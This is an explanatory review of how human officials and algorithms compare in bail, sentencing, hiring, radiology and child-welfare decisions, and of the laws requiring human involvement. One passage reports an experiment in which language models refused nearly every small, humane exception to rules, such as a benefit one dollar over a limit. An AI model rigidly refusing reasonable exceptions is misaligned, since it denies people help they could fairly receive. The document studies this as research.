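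Worse judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case before them. Their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. Years of experience and political affiliation didn't predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

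This evidence about the judges' reasons is only suggestive, and it does not show whether an agency could replace the better judges by adding the facts they use to the algorithm. The judges usually decided from the written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so most of what they knew was already on paper. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving algorithms the facts that skilled judges use. But the facts that the researchers coded from the reports explained almost none of the better judges' advantage, so adding them to an algorithm might not reproduce it.

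### Sentencing in Virginia

Sentencing judges may legitimately consider more than risk. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving them a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, along with a recommendation to keep low-risk people out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges changed their sentences in response, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

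According to an earlier version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), defendants who just qualified for a recommendation to be kept out of prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Yet judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

The clearest pattern in the judges' departures from the recommendations was leniency toward young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so they got high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. The tool increased young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points. According to the 2024 version, strict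 adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

These overrides are errors if sentencing should only prevent crime, but if culpability also matters, judges are considering something the score leaves out. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the same reluctance to jail young people affects bail, and that some of what earlier studies counted as bad prediction was therefore deliberate leniency. This may explain part of the New York result, but it doesn't explain much of the result in the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers looked at younger and older defendants separately.

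Judges' leniency was sometimes harder to defend. In Virginia, they were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores. Racial disparities in sentencing grew in the courts where the tool seemed to influence judges most.

### Recruiters who overrule a test

Companies can measure the results of hiring more easily, since they know how long each new worker stays. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that filled jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst). They encouraged recruiters to use the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

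The researchers counted an exception each time a recruiter hired someone while a better-rated applicant went without a job. With *h* for hired and *n* for not hired, a recruiter's exception rate is

$$\frac{Y_h G_n + R_h (G_n + Y_n)}{\text{largest number of exceptions possible}}$$

where *G*, *Y* and *R* are the numbers of green, yellow and red applicants. Suppose three greens, two yellows and one red apply for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one green and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. The worst possible choice, the red and a yellow, would have made seven, so the exception rate is 2/7, or 29 percent. The average in the firms was 22 percent.

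Recruiters whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. If recruiters had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. Introducing the test lengthened jobs by about 26 percent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 percent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

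The main doubt is that the data don't include job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would seem to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a recruiter had passed over but who were hired in a later month. Greens passed over in favour of a red stayed 14 percent longer than the red did, and yellows stayed 12 percent longer. Greens passed over in favour of a yellow stayed 4 percent longer, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on. The researchers also found no sign that recruiters who made many exceptions were accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers. Many exceptions were therefore probably mistakes, though some may have been right.

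### Radiologists with extra information

Radiologists usually know a patient's medical history, which many image-reading systems don't receive. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how radiologists use this history. They asked 227 radiologists to assess past patients' chest X-rays in four conditions: with the image alone, with the AI's predicted probabilities, with the clinical history, and with both. The researchers measured the radiologists' accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

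Seeing the patient's history made the radiologists more accurate, but on average seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though those predictions were more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. The radiologists did move their answers towards the AI's. This made them more accurate when the AI's confidence was very high and less accurate when it was low. The predictions also helped when the radiologists themselves were uncertain, but did harm when they were confident.

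Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two errors. The first, automation neglect, is giving the AI too little weight relative to one's own information. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a disease at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply the odds by six, to 6 to 4, or 60 percent. A radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only the square root of six, about 2.4, and arrives at 38 percent. That is too low but still better than 20 percent, and the researchers show that automation neglect alone can't make assistance harmful. The harm comes from the second error, double counting, in which radiologists count the same evidence twice because they and the AI both read the same image.

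Given these errors, the researchers found that either a radiologist or the AI working alone would serve most patients best, and that few would do best with a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Many more would benefit from the combination if radiologists used the prediction correctly. The AI in the experiment is now old, but people still seem to underuse AI advice in newer studies. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment where the recommendations were in words rather than probabilities, participants also stuck to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

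Doctors' responses to AI advice can change with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs while a hospital system introduced an AI tool. Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged in the first year. By the second year they rejected 12 percent, and the rate then levelled off. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped checking its findings. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none.

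The study does not yet show which radiologists were right. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. In 54 percent of these cases, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on the second scan. Some of the original clots may never have existed, and treatment may have dissolved others. But fewer than 4 percent of patients had a second scan. Death rates stayed about the same after the tool was introduced.

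### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, is hard to demonstrate. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes pathologists who used a model to distinguish types of liver cancer. Their accuracy rose when the model was right and fell when it was wrong. The fall does not by itself show automation bias, because anyone who takes advice will sometimes be misled by it, and following a model that is usually right can be sensible.

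Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, compared how people respond to advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants saw a prediction along with warning signs that it might be wrong. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from an expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. This is evidence against special deference to machines, but participants could still have trusted both sources too much.

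The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person. Participants did this whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. An official who behaves this way will treat different groups more unequally, even if the advice is equally accurate for all of them.

The civil servants in the third experiment showed no such pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might fade, and a single experiment can't show whether civil servants are normally less prone to selective adherence than other people.

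In a study described in the checklist, judges read about imaginary defendants, and some also saw an estimate of the risk of reoffending. Seeing the estimate lowered the chance of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 percent and raised it for poor defendants from 45.8 to 61.2 percent. The judges apparently interpreted the same kind of information differently depending on the defendant's background.

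### Combinations of people and AI across many experiments

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23. So on average there was no complementarity, which requires the combination to beat both.

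Combining people with AI tended to produce better results than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI has made a mistake and should be overridden. The combination also did worse on tasks that required a decision than on tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

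These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they provide little evidence about how people work with the much stronger systems of 2026. As AI improves, adding a person lowers accuracy on more tasks, unless people also get better at using the AI or have information it lacks. The model by Amin and colleagues implies the same for people who never learn to stop double-counting shared evidence.

### Caseworkers in job centres and other offices

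Caseworkers who decide what help an unemployed person gets may want AI to strengthen their position rather than to make better predictions. For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Ammitzbøll Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) held a workshop with 35 Danish caseworkers from several public services, then interviewed five who specialised in job placement. The caseworkers thought AI would be valuable if it gave them more influence with managers when a case needed extra money, or with an unemployed person when assigning a placement.

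An official who uses a score this way has already decided and wants support for the decision, and might leave out a score that contradicted it. The study also found that caseworkers rely on one another when they document cases, so a tool designed for one person could fail to account for some of how they reach decisions.

For *From Satisficing to Artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed front-line officials about whether they ignored algorithmic tools, deferred to them or combined them with their own judgment. Combining the two, which Snow calls "artificing", was the most common response, followed by ignoring the tool. Deference was rare. How officials used a tool seemed to depend on whether they understood it and saw value in it, what they thought of human judgment, whether they had a chance to modify the tool, and whether its results matched their expectations.

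The last of these is a warning sign, as it was when the Douglas County teams explained away scores that differed from their own view. Interviews can't show whether combining advice with judgment led to better decisions. The better and worse bail judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and both groups could truthfully have told Snow that they combined its advice with their own judgment.

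### Information, feedback, time and incentives

Officials have the best chance of improving on an algorithm when their job includes gathering new information. SODAS found that in Michigan's child-protection system, the screeners who chose which allegations to investigate did significantly worse than an equally selective algorithm, while the investigators, who gather new facts after taking over a case, did roughly as well as it. It also found that studying one stage at a time exaggerates what algorithms could achieve. If both the screener and the investigator miss a child who is later harmed, such studies count the same harm twice when estimating what an algorithm could prevent.

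Extra facts help only people who know what the facts mean, and people need feedback to learn that. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Algorithms outperformed participants by a wider margin when participants weren't told immediately whether each prediction was right. Bail judges and recruiters rarely get such quick feedback. The recruiters in the hiring study probably didn't supervise the people they hired, so they may never have noticed that the people they made exceptions for left early. Radiologists can sometimes check their judgement against a later scan, but few patients have one.

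These studies provide less direct evidence about time, because none of them randomly gave some officials more of it. Deciding quickly may have made the bail judges more likely to react to a missing telephone number or a recent violent case, but the better judges worked under the same conditions. In the blood-clot study, each radiologist's monthly scans nearly doubled while the time from order to diagnosis stayed the same. Rejections of the AI's findings fell over the same years, and the heavier workload could be part of the reason.

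Incentives can lead an official to follow or depart from a score for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble. An algorithm's advice can change those incentives. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50 percent, or by 30 to 40 percent in another version of the paper. This is probably because a judge can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a violent crime.

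Virginia's sentencing of sex offenders may be another example. The state gave judges a separate risk score for these offenders, which authorised longer sentences for those at high risk but not shorter ones for those at low risk. Average sentences fell anyway, perhaps because judges could use a low score to justify leniency.

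## More data and language models as an alternative to discretion

Some bail judges had information that let them improve on the algorithm, but an agency does not have to rely on each official to notice such information. It could add fields to its forms, link its records to other databases, have a language model read the free text in its files, or have a program ask people more questions. The case for discretion depends on none of these working better than an official.

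New data fields are slow to become useful. For example, a model that predicts foster-care placement within two years cannot learn how a field relates to placement until two years after caseworkers start filling it in. Data entry also takes up caseworkers' time, and Saxena and Guha found that those who had to enter information about families into algorithms did extra repair work. Linking databases is quicker but can import errors, as HMRC's airline records did. Caseworkers have been writing free text for years, so a language model can use it to fill in a new field for old cases whose outcomes the agency already knows.

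### What case notes contain that forms leave out

In 2022, *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared two records of the same child-protection cases in Washington State. Caseworkers had rated each family on a form, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, and had also written notes. The comparison relied on an earlier project that had coded the notes of 2,000 cases as numbers. In 31.5 percent of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no such risk. The figure was 27 percent for economic hardship and 25 percent for medical evidence of sexual abuse. Conversely, in 45 percent of the cases where the notes indicated that a child could protect themselves, the form showed at least a moderate risk on that point.

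Neither record is necessarily correct. A caseworker might rate the risk as high on the form because abuse had occurred, but write in the notes that a parent had since made the child safe. The paper concludes that human discretion is needed to fill such gaps. But the agency's files already contained the missing facts, so the comparison supports having a computer read the notes at least as strongly as it supports discretion.

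Language models can now do some of this reading. American child-welfare databases usually reduce a family's drug and alcohol problems to one yes-or-no entry, if they record them at all. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) identified the substances mentioned in investigation reports using a model small enough to run on an agency's own computers. When a reviewer checked samples of its positive answers, all were right for alcohol and opioids, and 99 percent were right for cannabis and stimulants. Only 56 percent were right for hallucinogens and 35 percent for inhalants. In one report, the model mistook acid used to prepare crack cocaine for LSD.

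Rare facts are harder to find reliably. Suppose a model wrongly flags two reports in every 1,000 for any given substance. If 200 of the 1,000 reports really involve alcohol, about 99 percent of the alcohol flags are right. If only one involves inhalants, about two in three inhalant flags are wrong. Facts as unusual as Professor Glotz's broken leg are the best argument for discretion, and if a model were used to find them, many of its flags would be wrong unless it made almost no mistakes. Perron and colleagues' model also extracted the phrases behind each answer, so an official can catch some of these errors.

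Language models can also have trouble with longer cases. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a large Canadian child-welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed in its care system so long. The researchers used Llama 3.1 to judge whether each of about 6,000 case notes was relevant to the goals in the family's plan. Its answers matched those of human readers on 80 percent of notes from short cases, but only 73 percent of notes from long ones.

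Some of these errors had technical causes, such as unfamiliar hospital acronyms, and a newer model might avoid them. Others arose because the right answer was unclear. For example, one plan called for a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between the parents. The researchers had to ask colleagues at the agency whether this counted as progress on the plan. They learned that managers and front-line staff might disagree, and a better language model could not settle that disagreement.

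### Searching text for facts that would change a decision

An official who already has a score needs to know which facts in a thick file would change the decision. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, train a language model to find them. Let *Z* be the existing recommendation and *S* a set of findings in the text. The value of the findings is

$$V = E[u(Z,S)] - E[u(Z)]$$

where *u* is the payoff from the best decision someone could make with that information. A fact that the recommendation already reflects has no value by this measure, however alarming it is, so the method guards against double counting.

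The value also depends on the payoff. In the earlier example of 1,000 hotline reports, a violent former partner's return raised the risk of serious harm from 10 to 40 percent. If the payoff is accuracy, meaning the share of correct predictions, this fact is worth nothing, because harm is still less likely than not. If missing one child is as bad as making four needless visits, the fact reduces the total loss from the equivalent of 400 needless visits to 250, a gain of 0.15 of a visit per report. Someone has to choose the payoff before training begins, and Guo and colleagues used accuracy.

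To train the model, they first have a language model list the findings in past texts. They then estimate how the findings and the recommendation together relate to the outcome. For each past case, they select the smallest set of findings that would have improved the decision most, and train the model to produce that set. A final round of training rewards the model in proportion to the improvement and gives no reward for a finding that isn't in the text.

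In one test, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, using the full conversation and a recommendation based on earlier raters' answers. They were right 49.8 percent of the time with only these, 60.9 percent when also given a model's findings, and 48.2 percent when instead given another model's direct prediction. The participants already had the full conversation, so the findings helped by showing them what mattered in it. Findings also raised a language model's accuracy in predicting whether a conference would accept a scientific paper, from 76.6 to 78.9 percent, even though the model already had the reviews the findings came from.

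The study did not cover casework. Its method is weakest on uncommon facts, because it discards findings that are too rare for it to estimate their effect. By the paper's rule of thumb, if 10 percent of cases have the outcome, an estimate accurate to within five percentage points needs about 138 examples, so a fact that comes up twice a year would never qualify. When two doctors reviewed the model's findings on heart patients, they thought most were sensible, but one noticed that the model had missed a patient's history of heart problems.

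### Asking the applicant

A program can also ask people for facts that nobody has recorded. Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 82 New York City benefits in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*. One language model played applicants from invented households, while others questioned them and decided which benefits they qualified for. The researchers scored each system from 0 to 100 using F1, which is high only if a system finds most eligible applicants and rarely approves ineligible ones.

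GPT-4o scored 35.7 when it reasoned step by step. The models often stopped asking questions too soon, and some asked a child's age without checking that the household had a child. GPT-4o scored 55.6 when it first turned the written rules into a program and asked a question whenever the program lacked a value. One of the researchers did the same job and got 90 percent of 39 decisions right, which is a different measure but shows that the task was feasible. Newer models would probably do much better than GPT-4o, but real applicants may be more confused or guarded than simulated ones.

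A program built from the rules collects only the facts needed to apply them. This is enough to check an income limit, but not to handle a hotline call in which the important question depends on something odd the caller has just said. *PeerCoPilot* (2025), an assistant for behavioural-health organisations, uses GPT-4 to suggest follow-up questions for staff to ask and fixed formulas to assess eligibility for benefits.

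### Whether a model can rethink a rule before deciding

Alkhatib and Bernstein argued in 2019 that algorithms can refine a criterion only after a decision. They included systems that learn by trial and error, because these also get feedback only after they act. A language model that reasons in words before answering can consider what a rule is for while the case is undecided, so their description does not fit it.

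In early tests, models seldom used this ability to make exceptions. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 people and 13 language models the same dilemmas. In one, 79 percent of people approved a welfare benefit for a family that earned a dollar more than the limit. Across the dilemmas, models refused nearly every exception, however small. Asking them to reason step by step helped only slightly. When the researchers told GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it still refused to buy flour that cost one cent more than a friend's limit, because the friend might be upset. Training OpenAI's models on 50 human explanations made their decisions more like people's, even in unrelated situations.

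Agreement with people is a questionable standard here. If the law sets the income limit, an official who waives it may be acting unlawfully, and a family two dollars over the limit could reasonably expect a waiver too.

Newer models can weigh circumstances much better, at least in criminal cases. For *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 cases from 18 countries. Lawyers wrote up the court's judgment in each case, along with one that applied the statute rigidly and one based on unsupported grounds. In the 128 test cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's judgment 120 times, to the rigid one seven times and to the unsupported one once.

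The 2019 claim therefore no longer holds for algorithms in general. However, the models in this test received a prepared file with the evidence, background, statutes and precedents, so the test measured judgment on a nearly complete record. Courts can also be wrong, and because the cases were public, some may have been in a model's training data.

Language models can also be inconsistent. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two language models each rank the same homeless households in St. Louis by vulnerability twice, using the households' real questionnaire answers. The correlation between a model's two rankings was never higher than 0.48 (1 would mean identical rankings), and in one group it was only 0.03. The researchers used small, now outdated models because the records were too confidential to send to an outside company.

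Many agencies face the same restriction, but it is less of a disadvantage as local models improve. In Tu and colleagues' study, a 27-billion-parameter open model came closest to the court's judgment in 55 percent of cases. With added software that made the model establish each element of the offence before judging and gave it lessons from earlier cases, the figure rose to 85 percent, about the same as for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

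### How agencies use language models

Agencies' public accounts mostly describe language models being used to support decisions. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2026) describes tools that answer child-welfare workers' questions about policy, summarise case histories and help with documentation, some already used in several US states. It holds that decisions about a child's safety require human judgment. According to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, Australia's social services department has committed to have people check all AI outputs and not to use AI for activities that significantly affect individuals.

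These describe policy and don't show whether decisions improved. A summary can also influence a decision by omitting a fact that would have changed the official's mind. Checking for such omissions takes staff time, which may be scarce. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that view from an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture.

### Gaps that remain

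A language model can't read a fact that nobody has written down. Perron and colleagues examined 100 reports in which their model had found a substance problem but no particular substance, and 92 contained only general terms such as "drug use". Writing something down also loses information. When Tu and colleagues replaced audio recordings with written descriptions, their system's average accuracy fell by 24 percentage points. A hotline worker who hears a frightened caller has more information than someone who reads the allegation later, although a model given the audio of the call might have that information too.

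The law may also forbid an agency to collect a fact. This is a reason for discretion only if the official may lawfully use the fact. Suppose an agency may not obtain a parent's psychiatric records, but a relative mentions the parent's diagnosis to a screener on the phone. If the law allows the screener to consider the diagnosis, the screener can use information that the database can't include. If the law bars any use of the diagnosis, a screener who acts on it is evading the rule.

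People may hide facts once they know that a score depends on them. Suppose the agency asks all 1,000 families in the earlier example whether the violent former partner has returned. If everyone answers truthfully, the loss falls from 400 to 250, as before. He has returned in 60 of the families where a child will be harmed. If half of those 60 hide it, the agency finds only 30 of the 100 endangered children and still makes 90 needless visits. The loss is then 4 × 70 + 90, or 370, so most of the benefit disappears.

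Failing to cooperate or answer questions can also count against people who have nothing to hide. On the Washington form, poor cooperation with the agency was the strongest predictor of a high overall risk rating, although it measures how parents respond to a caseworker rather than whether the child is safe. In St. Louis, unanswered questions affected the language models' rankings. People conceal things from officials too, but an official has time to earn their trust. Moon and colleagues' partners at the Canadian agency said that caseworkers often help families beyond their formal duties to build rapport.

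Caseworkers may also adapt their notes. Moon and colleagues cite research in which caseworkers who knew a tool's limitations manipulated its inputs to avoid wrong results. If a language model processed their notes, a caseworker who wanted a service for a family could use phrases the model associated with need. This might help that family, but it would make the notes less reliable for everyone else.

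More data would not settle conflicts between goals either, because someone still has to choose how much weight a language model should give to keeping families together.

### The cost of closer surveillance

Collecting more data also burdens families, and poor families are likely to be burdened most. County databases record jail stays and the use of public services, but they may have no record of parents who pay a private clinic for addiction treatment. Linking more public databases would therefore add most to the files of people the government already watches closely. If the extra entries raise these families' scores, the families may get more visits, which create more entries.

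Perron and colleagues list "population-level surveillance", meaning tracking trends in drug use, as one opportunity their method offers. But an agency could attach the same labels to individual families' files. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that research on child-welfare records is "entangled with issues of oppression and surveillance".

The hotline example shows how an agency could weigh the burden of asking. If everyone tells the truth, asking all 1,000 families about the former partner saves the equivalent of 150 needless visits, so the question is worth asking only if it burdens a family less than about a seventh as much as a needless visit. With the concealment described above, asking saves the equivalent of only 30 visits, and the burden would have to be less than about a thirty-third of that of a visit. An official who asks only when something in the call suggests a violent partner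 would intrude on fewer families, but might also choose whom to ask based on accent or address.

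## Laws that require a human decision-maker

The law may prevent an agency from letting a model decide, even if the model analyzes the agency's files well. European data-protection law limits fully automated decisions, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of certain systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Under administrative law, officials who have discretion must be willing to use it in the individual case and must inform themselves before they do, whether or not they use a computer.

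### Decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The UK kept nearly the same wording after leaving the EU, as Fieldfisher's *Article 22* sets out.

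Some breaches are easy to recognise. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and the duty to inform people about automated decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts from 2018 to 2022 with no human review, and that Uber has appealed.

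Public agencies that use risk scores usually have an official sign each decision, so it is less clear when Article 22 applies. Green points out that, read literally, the article stops applying as soon as any person is nominally involved, which gives agencies a reason to add someone who approves decisions without reviewing them. European regulators read the article more strictly and hold that a token gesture does not count as human involvement.

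The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of this loophole in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied a poor score. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender had the final say. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have been the decision-maker and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. A risk score that an outside company supplies to an agency could likewise count as the decision. The judgment applies less directly to an agency that runs its own tool.

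On 5 February 2026 the UK replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organisation that makes a significant decision solely by machine must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. When the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records, a machine may decide alone only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law.

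### Meaningful human involvement

Whether the UK safeguards apply depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this definition must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using a computer to evaluate or predict things about a person, for example by calculating a risk score. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

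*Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, treats human involvement as meaningful only if someone can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this involvement from human intervention, which is a review that a person can request after a machine has decided. Offering human appeals therefore does not make a benefits agency's original decisions any less automated.

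A tool that an organisation calls decision support may still be making automated decisions. The UK regulator, the ICO, found that many employers described their recruitment software this way when in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. In one example from the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a hospital sorts incoming patients by predicted urgency. If nobody is meaningfully involved in the sorting, it is automated decision-making, even though doctors then treat the patients.

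These criteria come partly from draft guidance. The ICO's consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*. The ICO still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026.

Parliament requires much less human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, so an opportunity that nobody uses is enough to keep a decision out of that category.

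### Systems that people can oversee

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, policing, courts and decisions about public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

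Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed above, so anyone relying on Article 14 should check which date is in force.

Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do. Even if a developer provides clear explanations, a warning about automation bias and an override button, an official could still approve every recommendation without reading it.

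### Keeping an open mind and making inquiries

English administrative law forbids officials to fetter their discretion, which means binding themselves in advance so that they no longer consider the individual case. In the *British Oxygen* case of 1970, the House of Lords allowed a ministry to refuse grants for any item that cost less than £25, provided it was willing to listen to an applicant with something new to say. An agency may therefore adopt a general policy of following an algorithm's score. But according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it would fetter officials' discretion if, for example, it allowed them only to accept or reject an algorithm's recommendation when they have the power to choose among several outcomes.

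The duty to make inquiries comes from the *Tameside* case, which the House of Lords decided in 1976. Samiul Huq (2026) retells it in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. A newly elected council in Tameside cancelled a plan to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, so it had to choose pupils for the grammar schools within a few months. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State for Education thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

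Lord Diplock examined whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, and a merely imperfect selection process would not have made it unreasonable. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a tolerable selection without them.

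Later courts have applied the duty cautiously. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court held that it is mainly for the public authority to decide what inquiries to make. A court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough and the missing information was so central that deciding without it was irrational. But in *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal confirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

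Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends to algorithms. Paul Craig, whose textbook Samiul Huq cites, thinks it should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and doubts that the usual standard of review is strict enough. Huq would keep the standard but argues that authorities should have to check whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as inquire into the facts of the case. An agency that relies heavily on a tool would then need to know more about it. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where the key data came from or how good they are.

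These are arguments about what courts should hold. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* considers whether people can challenge a decision because the authority failed to collect the data it needed, and treats this as a question lawyers are still working out. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has begun a project on automated decisions in the public sector. According to Mondaq's *AI and public law*, the Commission accepts that even basic points remain unsettled, such as whether a public body may use automation to carry out a particular statutory function.

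### An official who signs 200 recommendations a day

Suppose a benefits officer handles 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day and follows 99 percent of them. The officer has, on average, 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each case and overrides two recommendations a day.

The agreement rate alone does not show whether the officer improves the decisions. If exactly two recommendations are wrong and the officer overrides those two, every decision that day is correct. If 20 are wrong, the officer misses at least 18. In that case, an officer who picks the two overrides at random will correct about one mistake every five days and override nine correct recommendations in the same period.

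Under data-protection law, the agency would have to show that the officer really considers the cases. In 2019 the British regulator warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). Reviewers must also be confident that nobody will penalise them for an override. Notes on the two overrides would not be enough, because they would not show that the officer had considered the other 198 cases.

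The consequences of failing this test depend on which law applies. Under the GDPR, the agency would need one of the exceptions to continue. In the UK, it could usually continue if it provided the safeguards, though it might have to stop if the recommendations drew on health records. For the intelligence services, the officer's power to say no would probably be enough by itself.

The AI Act sets requirements for the software, the officer's training and the officer's authority to disagree, so officers could agree with the software 99 percent of the time without breaching Article 14. The requirement that comes closest to addressing missing data is that overseers can understand the system's limitations. For instance, an officer should be able to learn that a score leaves out anything the claimant has said since the last application. But this would not tell the officer what a particular claimant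 said.

Administrative law comes closest to requiring the decision-maker to know the missing fact. An officer who often agrees with the algorithm does not fetter their discretion if they would listen to a good reason to disagree, although that is hard to do in under two and a half minutes. Under *Tameside*, a court could ask whether the authority had the information it needed. A child-protection supervisor in England who followed a score without reading the new allegation would be open to challenge, because the allegation is central to the legal question. A supervisor who failed to ask whether a former partner had moved back in would be much less open to challenge, since a court would not intervene just because the question was sensible.

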